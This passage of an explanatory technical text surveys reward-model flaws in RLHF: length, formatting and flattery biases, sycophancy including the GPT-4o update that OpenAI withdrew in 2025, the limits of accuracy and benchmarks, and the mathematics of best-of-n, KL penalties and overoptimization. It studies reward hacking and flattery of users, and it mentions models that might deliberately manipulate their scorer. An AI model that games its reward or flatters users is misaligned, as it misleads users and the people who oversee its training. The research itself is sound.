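| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
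| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, did well only when the correct solution was the longer one, while the other four did better when it was the shorter one. The paper's length correction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions to 75.5% and hardly changed its accuracy on concise ones. The same correction lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose correct solutions to 46.6%, which suggests that DeBERTa had been judging these solutions almost entirely by length.

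Reward models also respond to formatting and tone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases related to the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold phrases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines biases related to lists, jargon and vagueness. In its example of jargon, a plain statement that exercise helps with blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

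To separate style from quality, *BiasReducer* (2026) uses real users' votes to build Arena-StyleConflict, which tests reward models on pairs where the two conflict. In each pair, one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the user preferred the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will get these pairs wrong.

Papers disagree on whether developers can fix these biases one at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* finds that targeted corrections largely work. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting for one shifts optimization toward the others. Both could be right, since a correction can remove the bias it targets and leave the rest for the policy to exploit.

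### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. A common explanation is that raters like agreement and reward models learn this from them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked three preference datasets and found a weaker pattern. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed more with the user minus how often it agreed less.

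| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right. But in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, people strongly favored agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly favored disagreement. So the bias depends on who judges and on what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that when most claims in a dataset are valid, annotators could prefer agreement for good reasons and a reward model could still learn that agreement is good in general.

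A small bias in a reward model's scores is enough to change a policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light optimization makes a policy agree with a user's false belief more often if the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones. The effect is largest when the original policy agrees about half the time, and it nearly vanishes when the policy almost always agrees or almost always corrects. Sycophancy can also arise without a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which SFT on warmer conversations, with no preference training, made five models affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more.

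OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

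OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. But the trial illustrates how a test based on users' approval can miss flattery, because it measured much the same preference that the new reward signal had reinforced.

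### Why held-out accuracy is an incomplete test

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. If the held-out verdicts come from the same judges as the training data, they contain the same biases. In the Australia example, most judges preferred the paragraph to "Canberra", so a reward model that correctly ranked "Canberra" higher would lose accuracy.

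Accuracy measured against true quality can also mislead. If we draw pairs of responses from the reference model and keep those that differ in quality, 60 of every 61 pairs contain "Canberra" and the plain "Sydney". The flawed reward model ranks these correctly, so its accuracy is 98%. If training then changes the policy so that it gives the paragraph 50% of the time, "Canberra" 40% and "Sydney" 10%, five of every six of its pairs that differ in quality contain "Canberra" and the paragraph. The same reward model ranks these incorrectly, so its accuracy is now 17%.

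Accuracy also does not measure the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives the policy's likely responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them all perfectly. They measure the spread of scores with reward variance, the variance of the score over responses drawn from the policy. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large.

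When each response has its own logit, the average update to a response's logit is its probability times its advantage (its score minus the policy's average score). Suppose the paragraph is now slightly worse than the plain "Sydney" because it also invents a history. The table compares three reward models whose scores all run from about −1 to 1. The third is the flawed reward model with 1 subtracted from each score.

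| Reward model | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Paragraph | Reward variance | Average update to "Canberra" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order, well separated | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.26 | 0.242 |
| Correct order, poorly separated | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Paragraph ranked first | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.230 |

The poorly separated reward model makes no ranking errors, but "Canberra" gains about 19 times more slowly with it than with the well-separated one. The flawed model ranks the paragraph above "Canberra", yet the correct answer at first gains almost as fast with it as with the well-separated model. The paragraph's logit rises by only 0.016 because the policy rarely produces it. The ranking error matters more later, when "Canberra" has replaced "Sydney" and the paragraph is the only response with an above-average score.

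The gaps don't affect best-of-n. The first two reward models would always select the same response from the same samples, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. The flawed reward model would select the paragraph whenever it appeared among the samples, so a rare error that hardly affects early training can affect selection immediately.

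Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with their five learned reward models, with ArmoRM, which served as the measure of true quality, and with a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps between scores. They put all scores on a common scale so that a reward model couldn't do better just by giving larger scores. The compressed version was perfectly accurate, but it raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate learned models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned model even worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from learned models leveled off sooner than those from ArmoRM, and true quality could start to fall.

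After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. Accuracy still mattered in a second experiment with public reward models, where the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but was inaccurate and didn't produce a matching gain in true quality. The best reward model also differed between policies.

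*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds that some errors are harmless or even useful. If a bad response's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, training will generally make that response less likely anyway. Scoring a mediocre response too low can help, because a policy that often produces it may otherwise settle on it and take a very long time to find a better one. In a simulation with scores of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest, the policy first moved to the mediocre response and stalled. With the mediocre response's score lowered to −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

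### What benchmark scores predict

Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, so they share its weaknesses. RewardBench, the first widely used one, tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a language model.

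*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. One set of questions has several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Reward models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best overall score was 84.1%, but the same model scored only 66.3% at judging whether a response followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

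The new benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 responses to questions on math, code, facts and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance was 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing among the best few reward models.

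A reward model's score was a much weaker guide to how well it worked in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO and 17 different reward models. Low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped; they had started from a different model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

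Later work hasn't closed this gap. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a ranking error when the worse response still scores below the policy's average. Its correlation with the gain was usually higher but also stayed below 0.4. *R-Align* (2026) found a similar problem with judges that write out their reasoning. Two had comparable benchmark scores, but a policy trained with one kept improving while a policy trained with the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much better than other benchmarks' scores with the results of both best-of-n and PPO. This may not hold for reward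 models meant for users in general.

Making reward models larger has helped only a little. The best 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 76.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.8% for their best 8-billion-parameter model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found only marginal gains up to 70 billion parameters for reward models that output a single number. Judges that write out their reasoning improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

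## How does picking the top-scored sample turn small scoring errors into bad answers?

A reward model can rank almost every pair of answers correctly and still choose badly from a large batch, because an answer it overrates only has to appear once to be selected.

### The example from 1 sample to 256

In the Australia example, the flawed reward model scores "Sydney" 0, "Canberra" 1 and the polished paragraph 2, and the reference model produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Best-of-n returns "Sydney" only if all n samples are "Sydney", which has probability 0.60ⁿ. The paragraph stays out of the batch with probability 0.99ⁿ. The difference is the probability that "Canberra" wins:

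P(best-of-n returns "Canberra") = 0.99ⁿ − 0.60ⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues prove a general formula for the probability that best-of-n returns a response y, when the scorer gives every response a different score. It is the probability that all n samples score no higher than y, minus the probability that they all score strictly lower. Each of these is the matching probability for one sample, raised to the power n.

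| n | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | Paragraph | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

Accuracy peaks at n = 8, while the average score keeps rising. An extra sample makes the answer right if every earlier sample was "Sydney" and the new one is "Canberra", and makes it wrong if "Canberra" had the top score so far and the new sample is the paragraph. The eighth sample has a 1.1% chance of helping and a 0.9% chance of hurting. For the ninth, the chances are 0.7% and 0.9%, so accuracy starts to fall. From n = 94 on, best-of-n is less accurate than a single sample.

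A developer who looked only at scores would see nothing wrong. At n = 256, the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the reference model in 98% of comparisons when judged by reward model score (counting ties as half), but its win rate is 34% when judged by true quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) evaluates selection by true win rate and also finds best-of-n open to reward hacking.

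Making the error rarer delays the drop in accuracy but doesn't prevent it. If the paragraph has probability 0.001 and "Canberra" has 0.399, accuracy peaks at 99% with n = 12 and doesn't fall below that of a single sample until n = 919.

### Why average accuracy hides the error

The flawed reward model looks reliable on random pairs of answers from the reference model. It scores a wrong answer above the correct one only when "Canberra" is paired with the paragraph, which happens in 0.78% of pairs.

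Best-of-n doesn't sample pairs at random, though. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe what it does with score ranks. Let u be a response's rank, running from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank. The top rank among n samples has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the average quality of the selected response is

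V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the example, Q is 0 up to rank 0.60, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 above that. The integral again gives 0.99ⁿ − 0.60ⁿ. Answers in the top 1% of ranks make up 1% of the output at n = 1, 4% at n = 4 and 47% at n = 64, so as n grows, the quality of the whole system approaches the quality of that small group.

The formula also shows why a trial with small n can miss errors among the top-ranked answers. If two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, and quality runs from 0 to 1, their best-of-n results can differ by at most nδ. With δ = 0.01 and n = 4, the difference is at most 4 percentage points. In the example, the flawed reward model falls 3 points short of the 86% that a perfect scorer would reach at n = 4. A developer could easily accept the model on this evidence and then deploy it with n = 64.

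Average accuracy still has some use as a warning. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, looking for cases where a limit on n would improve results. A measure of quality among the top-ranked answers identified these cases with a score of 0.98, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, a difference within the margin of error. In their data, reward models that failed among the top-ranked answers were usually poor at ranking overall. Measuring the top answers separately is mainly useful for showing which values of n are risky.

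### Tilting by the same score

The tilted distribution, the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, follows a similar pattern when it uses the flawed scores.

| β | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | Paragraph | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.56 |

Weakening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.5 helps, but weakening it further makes the paragraph the most common answer. With accurate scores, β = 0.25 would have given 97% accuracy.

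No value of β gets above 72% accuracy here, while best-of-8 reaches 91%, because tilting depends on the size of the scores and best-of-n only on their order. If the paragraph scored 1.1 instead of 2, every number in the best-of-n table except the average score would stay the same, but tilting's accuracy at β = 0.25 would rise from 41% to 94%. If it scored 10, the best choice of β would give only 41% accuracy, hardly better than the reference model's 39%, and at β = 1 the policy would write the paragraph 99% of the time. A KL penalty can therefore fail when one rare answer has a greatly inflated score, even though best-of-8 would still be right about 90% of the time.

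### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

To compare best-of-n with a trained policy, researchers usually compute its KL divergence from the reference model with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The rank u of a response from the reference model has density 1, and the rank of the selected response has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over selected responses. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The scores don't appear in this formula, so it gives the same value for a good scorer and a bad one.

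This derivation treats ranks as continuous, as if the model never wrote the same response twice. A real model has a finite set of possible responses, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is then only an upper bound on the divergence. The table compares this bound with the exact divergence in the example.

| n | Formula, in nats | Exact value in the example, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
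| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 4.06 |

The exact divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always writes the paragraph, but the formula grows without limit as the developer draws more samples. The mismatch is worse with two equally likely responses, because the exact divergence then cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats.

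The formula is nearly exact for long answers such as essays and summaries, because a model rarely repeats itself word for word. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.02 nats for n = 100 and δ = one in a million. The formula is poor for short factual answers. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was already far off at around 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

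The exact values also allow a fairer comparison with tilting. At β = 0.5, the tilted policy is 0.58 nats from the reference model and 72% accurate. Best-of-4 is closer, at 0.48 nats, and 83% accurate. The tilted policy has the higher average score, since no policy at the same divergence can have a higher one, but some of that score comes from writing the paragraph more often.

### Errors that only disappoint

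Some scoring errors make selection less useful without ever making it harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate these from the errors that make quality fall. In their simplest case, the score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. For a response with score s, the expected quality is

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

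The gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in score. That fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. Suppose quality and noise both have variance 1, so the fraction is one half. The top-scored of 100 samples then has a score about 3.5 above average and a quality about 1.8 above average. With a perfect scorer, its quality would be 2.5 above average.

Picking the top-scored sample leads to the winner's curse, as in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The chosen answer is usually worse than its score suggests. Expected quality rises by only a fraction of the increase in score, but it does rise, so drawing more samples never hurts. Gao and colleagues did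 see quality fall in their experiments, so they concluded that something other than this kind of noise was responsible.

### Errors that make quality fall

The scoring errors may be independent of quality but have a differently shaped distribution. Suppose correct answers have quality 1, wrong ones have quality 0, and the score is quality plus an error. A response that scores 10 is either a correct answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. Which is more plausible depends on how quickly large errors become rare. For three kinds of error, the table shows how many times as likely a correct answer is to get a given score as a wrong one.

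| Score | Normal errors (standard deviation 1) | Laplace errors (scale 1) | Errors whose density falls as 1/error⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a very high score is nearly proof of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, which become rarer at a constant exponential rate, raising an already high score adds no further evidence that the answer is correct. In the last column, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally rare, so an extreme score is only weak evidence of a correct answer. If 39% of all answers are correct, a response there is correct 76% of the time when it scores 3, 49% when it scores 10, and 40% when it scores 100.

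Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-n when quality has an upper limit. As n grows, quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the reference model's average with errors like those in the last column. More samples can lower expected quality only if the error's density is not log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves upward somewhere. In their simulations with up to 512 samples, quality rose and then fell for the heaviest-tailed errors at every level of correlation they tried between score and quality. With a milder heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it would eventually fall. A curve that rises throughout a test may therefore still fall with more samples.

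Independent errors of this kind can undo the benefit of selection, but as the number of samples grows, they only bring quality back to that of a single sample. In the Australia example, accuracy falls to nearly zero. A drop that large requires an error that depends on the answer, and in this example a wrong answer gets the highest score.

Selection can go wrong even without an exact ranking mistake like that. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model selection as a comparison between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random wrong one. With many samples, the outcome depends only on the upper ends of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers.

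Suppose both distributions are normal, with a higher mean for correct answers and a larger standard deviation for wrong ones. Accuracy rises at first because of the means and later falls toward zero because of the spread. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

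If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point is about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. The estimate is rough because it ignores how common correct answers are, but it illustrates how sensitive the turning point is to the difference in standard deviations, which pairwise accuracy hardly measures. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with larger errors on worse answers, quality fell even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

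Gao and colleagues think the falls they measured come mainly from errors of this dependent kind, which they call extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this held for every answer in its training data. Strong selection then finds answers longer than any of those, where extra length has stopped helping. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) similarly attributes the rise and fall of best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K math problems to larger batches turning up less typical answers, on which the scorer is less reliable.

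### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the scores are trustworthy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

Their proof builds a policy that cheats rarely but on a huge scale. Pick a threshold t. With probability 10/t, the policy gives a response that scores above t, and otherwise it behaves like the reference model. The first kind of response adds about 10 or more to the average score, whatever t is. The KL cost is roughly

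(10/t) × log[(10/t) / P(score above t)].

Suppose the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³. If the policy scores above t = 1,000 in 1% of its responses, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. If it scores above t = 100,000 in one of every 10,000 responses, the divergence is 0.0024 nats. Even with β = 100, the penalty in the second case is only 0.24, while the score gain is at least 10. True quality has hardly changed, because 99.99% of the responses come from the same distribution as before. Raising t can make the score gain arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small.

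The formula for the tilted distribution also fails when scores are heavy-tailed, because its normalizing constant Z, the reference model's average of exp(score/β), is infinite. The KL-penalized objective then has no maximum, whatever the value of β.

The same trick fails when scores follow a standard normal distribution. Scores above 1,000 would be so rare that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats, and a higher threshold would require even more. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

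Kwa and colleagues find the same problem without KL divergence, when they accept only responses whose score exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. As the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted responses returns to its level before selection if scoring errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, while quality has a lighter tail.

The theorem shows that harmful policies with a good objective value exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that any model with a limited response length has a highest possible score, so "heavy-tailed" can only be an approximation. They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the distribution of scores looked approximately normal. An automated search for high-scoring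 token sequences found only modest scores on extremely improbable text. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by about 13 nats and raise its average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but it found no sign that these reward models are vulnerable to such policies.

If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed noise can't explain why quality falls in practice. Kwa and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, suspect that errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only for answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Those middling answers get all the very highest scores. The limiting quality should be 1, not the overall average of 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because a high score still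 favors the better answers among those with errors, as in the table for normal errors. The reference model sometimes gives answers much better than this limit.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026), which adapts the selection strategy to how the scores are distributed, uses the term "heavy tail" differently. It assumes that scores have a maximum and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to it.

### When is a fall inevitable?

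Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a general theorem about the shape of the quality curve. Let θ be the strength of selection, such as n in best-of-n, and let p_θ(u) be the density of the selected response's score rank. The theorem has three conditions:

- For any two strengths, the density under the stronger one divided by the density under the weaker one strictly increases with rank.
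- The derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ is continuous in u and strictly increases with it.
- True quality is never negative and has an upper limit.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. Its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio of the density for a larger batch to that for a smaller one is a constant times a positive power of u, and the derivative of the log density with respect to n is 1/n + log u. By the theorem, as selection gets stronger, average quality can only rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. The Australia example can produce all four patterns if we change the order in which the scorer ranks the answers.

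| Shape | Ranking, from lowest to highest score | Accuracy at n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Paragraph, "Sydney", "Canberra" | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Reward hacking (rise, then fall) | "Sydney", "Canberra", paragraph | 39% | 91% | 53% |
| "Reward grokking" (fall, then rise) | "Canberra", "Sydney", a paragraph that correctly names Canberra | 40% | 8% | 47% |
| Immediate decline | "Canberra", "Sydney", paragraph | 39% | under 0.1% | 0% |

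Khalaf and colleagues use the two ends of the score ranking to determine how the selected answer's quality changes as n grows. If quality rises with rank among the lowest-scored answers and falls with rank among the highest-scored ones, the selected answer's quality must rise and then fall. Reward hacking is "inevitable" in this sense, but it need not occur if the top-ranked answers really are the best.

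The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows quality to vary with rank in any way. Suppose an answer is good only if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.6 or above 0.99. The average quality of best-of-n is then 0.6ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It rises from 0.11 at n = 1 to 0.13 at n = 2, falls to 0.09 at n = 7, and then climbs toward 1. The average changes direction twice, even though all three conditions hold. The proof uses a result about averaging a fixed function under changing densities, but applies it to a function that changes with θ.

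Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds for best-of-n. The curve of quality against n can't change direction more times than the curve of quality against score rank. So if quality rises with rank and then falls, best-of-n quality can change direction at most once. If that fall continues to the top rank, the best n is finite. This covers the Australia example, where quality goes up at rank 0.60 and down at rank 0.99.

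The ranking curve may no longer have a single turn when a developer averages over many prompts. Easy questions might do best with a few samples and hard ones with hundreds, and Gui and colleagues note that the combined curve can then have several peaks. A drop in average quality at one value of n therefore doesn't prove that every larger value is worse.

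## How fast does true quality fall as selection gets stronger?

In theory, stronger selection can keep raising true quality, stop raising it, or ruin it, depending on the scorer's errors. To find out which happens with real reward models, researchers optimize against one in steps and measure true quality at each step.

### The first curves, from human judges

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how strongly each policy was optimized. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's ratings became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

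The text at the far end of this curve is strange. A policy about 250 nats from the supervised model began its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of its summaries used the same template, with a stubborn person, three question marks, a remark about negative effects and a closing plea for help. They still gave the rough gist of their posts.

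The pleas may come from a specific scoring error. When researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the same project scored the altered version higher 66% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake about a quarter of the time. The connection is a guess, because a different reward model may be behind the strange summaries.

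Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, selecting by three reward models and by the word-overlap metric ROUGE. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers on only about 57% of pairs from the supervised models and 50% of pairs from a model trained with human feedback.

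At the same average reward, labelers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved much further from the supervised model. Best-of-2,048 is at most 6.6 nats from the supervised model, and reaching 250 nats with best-of-n would take about 10¹⁰⁹ samples.

### Replacing people with a gold model

Gao and colleagues wanted complete curves for many reward models, which would have required too many human comparisons. They replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its score as true quality. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter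 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that gain.

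Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
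| d at which the gain is back to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Since KL divergence is d squared, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The Australia example with the flawed reward model roughly follows the best-of-n law. Fitting the law to the accuracies at n = 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256, with d taken from the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, gives α = 1.09 and β = 0.575.

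| n | Actual change in accuracy, in points | Change according to the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +44 | +50 |
| 8 | +52 | +50 |
| 16 | +46 | +42 |
| 64 | +14 | +12 |
| 256 | −31 | −29 |
| 1,024 | −39 | −76 |

Accuracy starts at 39%, so it can't drop by 76 points. Any measure of quality with a lower limit has to level off, but both of Gao and colleagues' formulas eventually fall without limit, so they can hold only over a limited range. The formula for reinforcement learning also breaks down close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

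Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The law then predicted gold scores well when they extended best-of-n to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their test of the reinforcement learning law was weaker because they had already seen the data they extrapolated to. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which is the only score a developer can see without asking anyone to judge the outputs.

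### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust, and β shrank smoothly under both methods as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, so only β changed. Small changes in β have large effects because β appears inside the exponential that sets the peak. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

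More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

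Gao and colleagues saw no sign that a stronger policy finds the proxy's errors sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may fail for models capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately.

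A stronger KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score in these experiments. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. The penalty therefore acted as a form of early stopping, which can keep a policy from going past the peak. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings, and PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each update.

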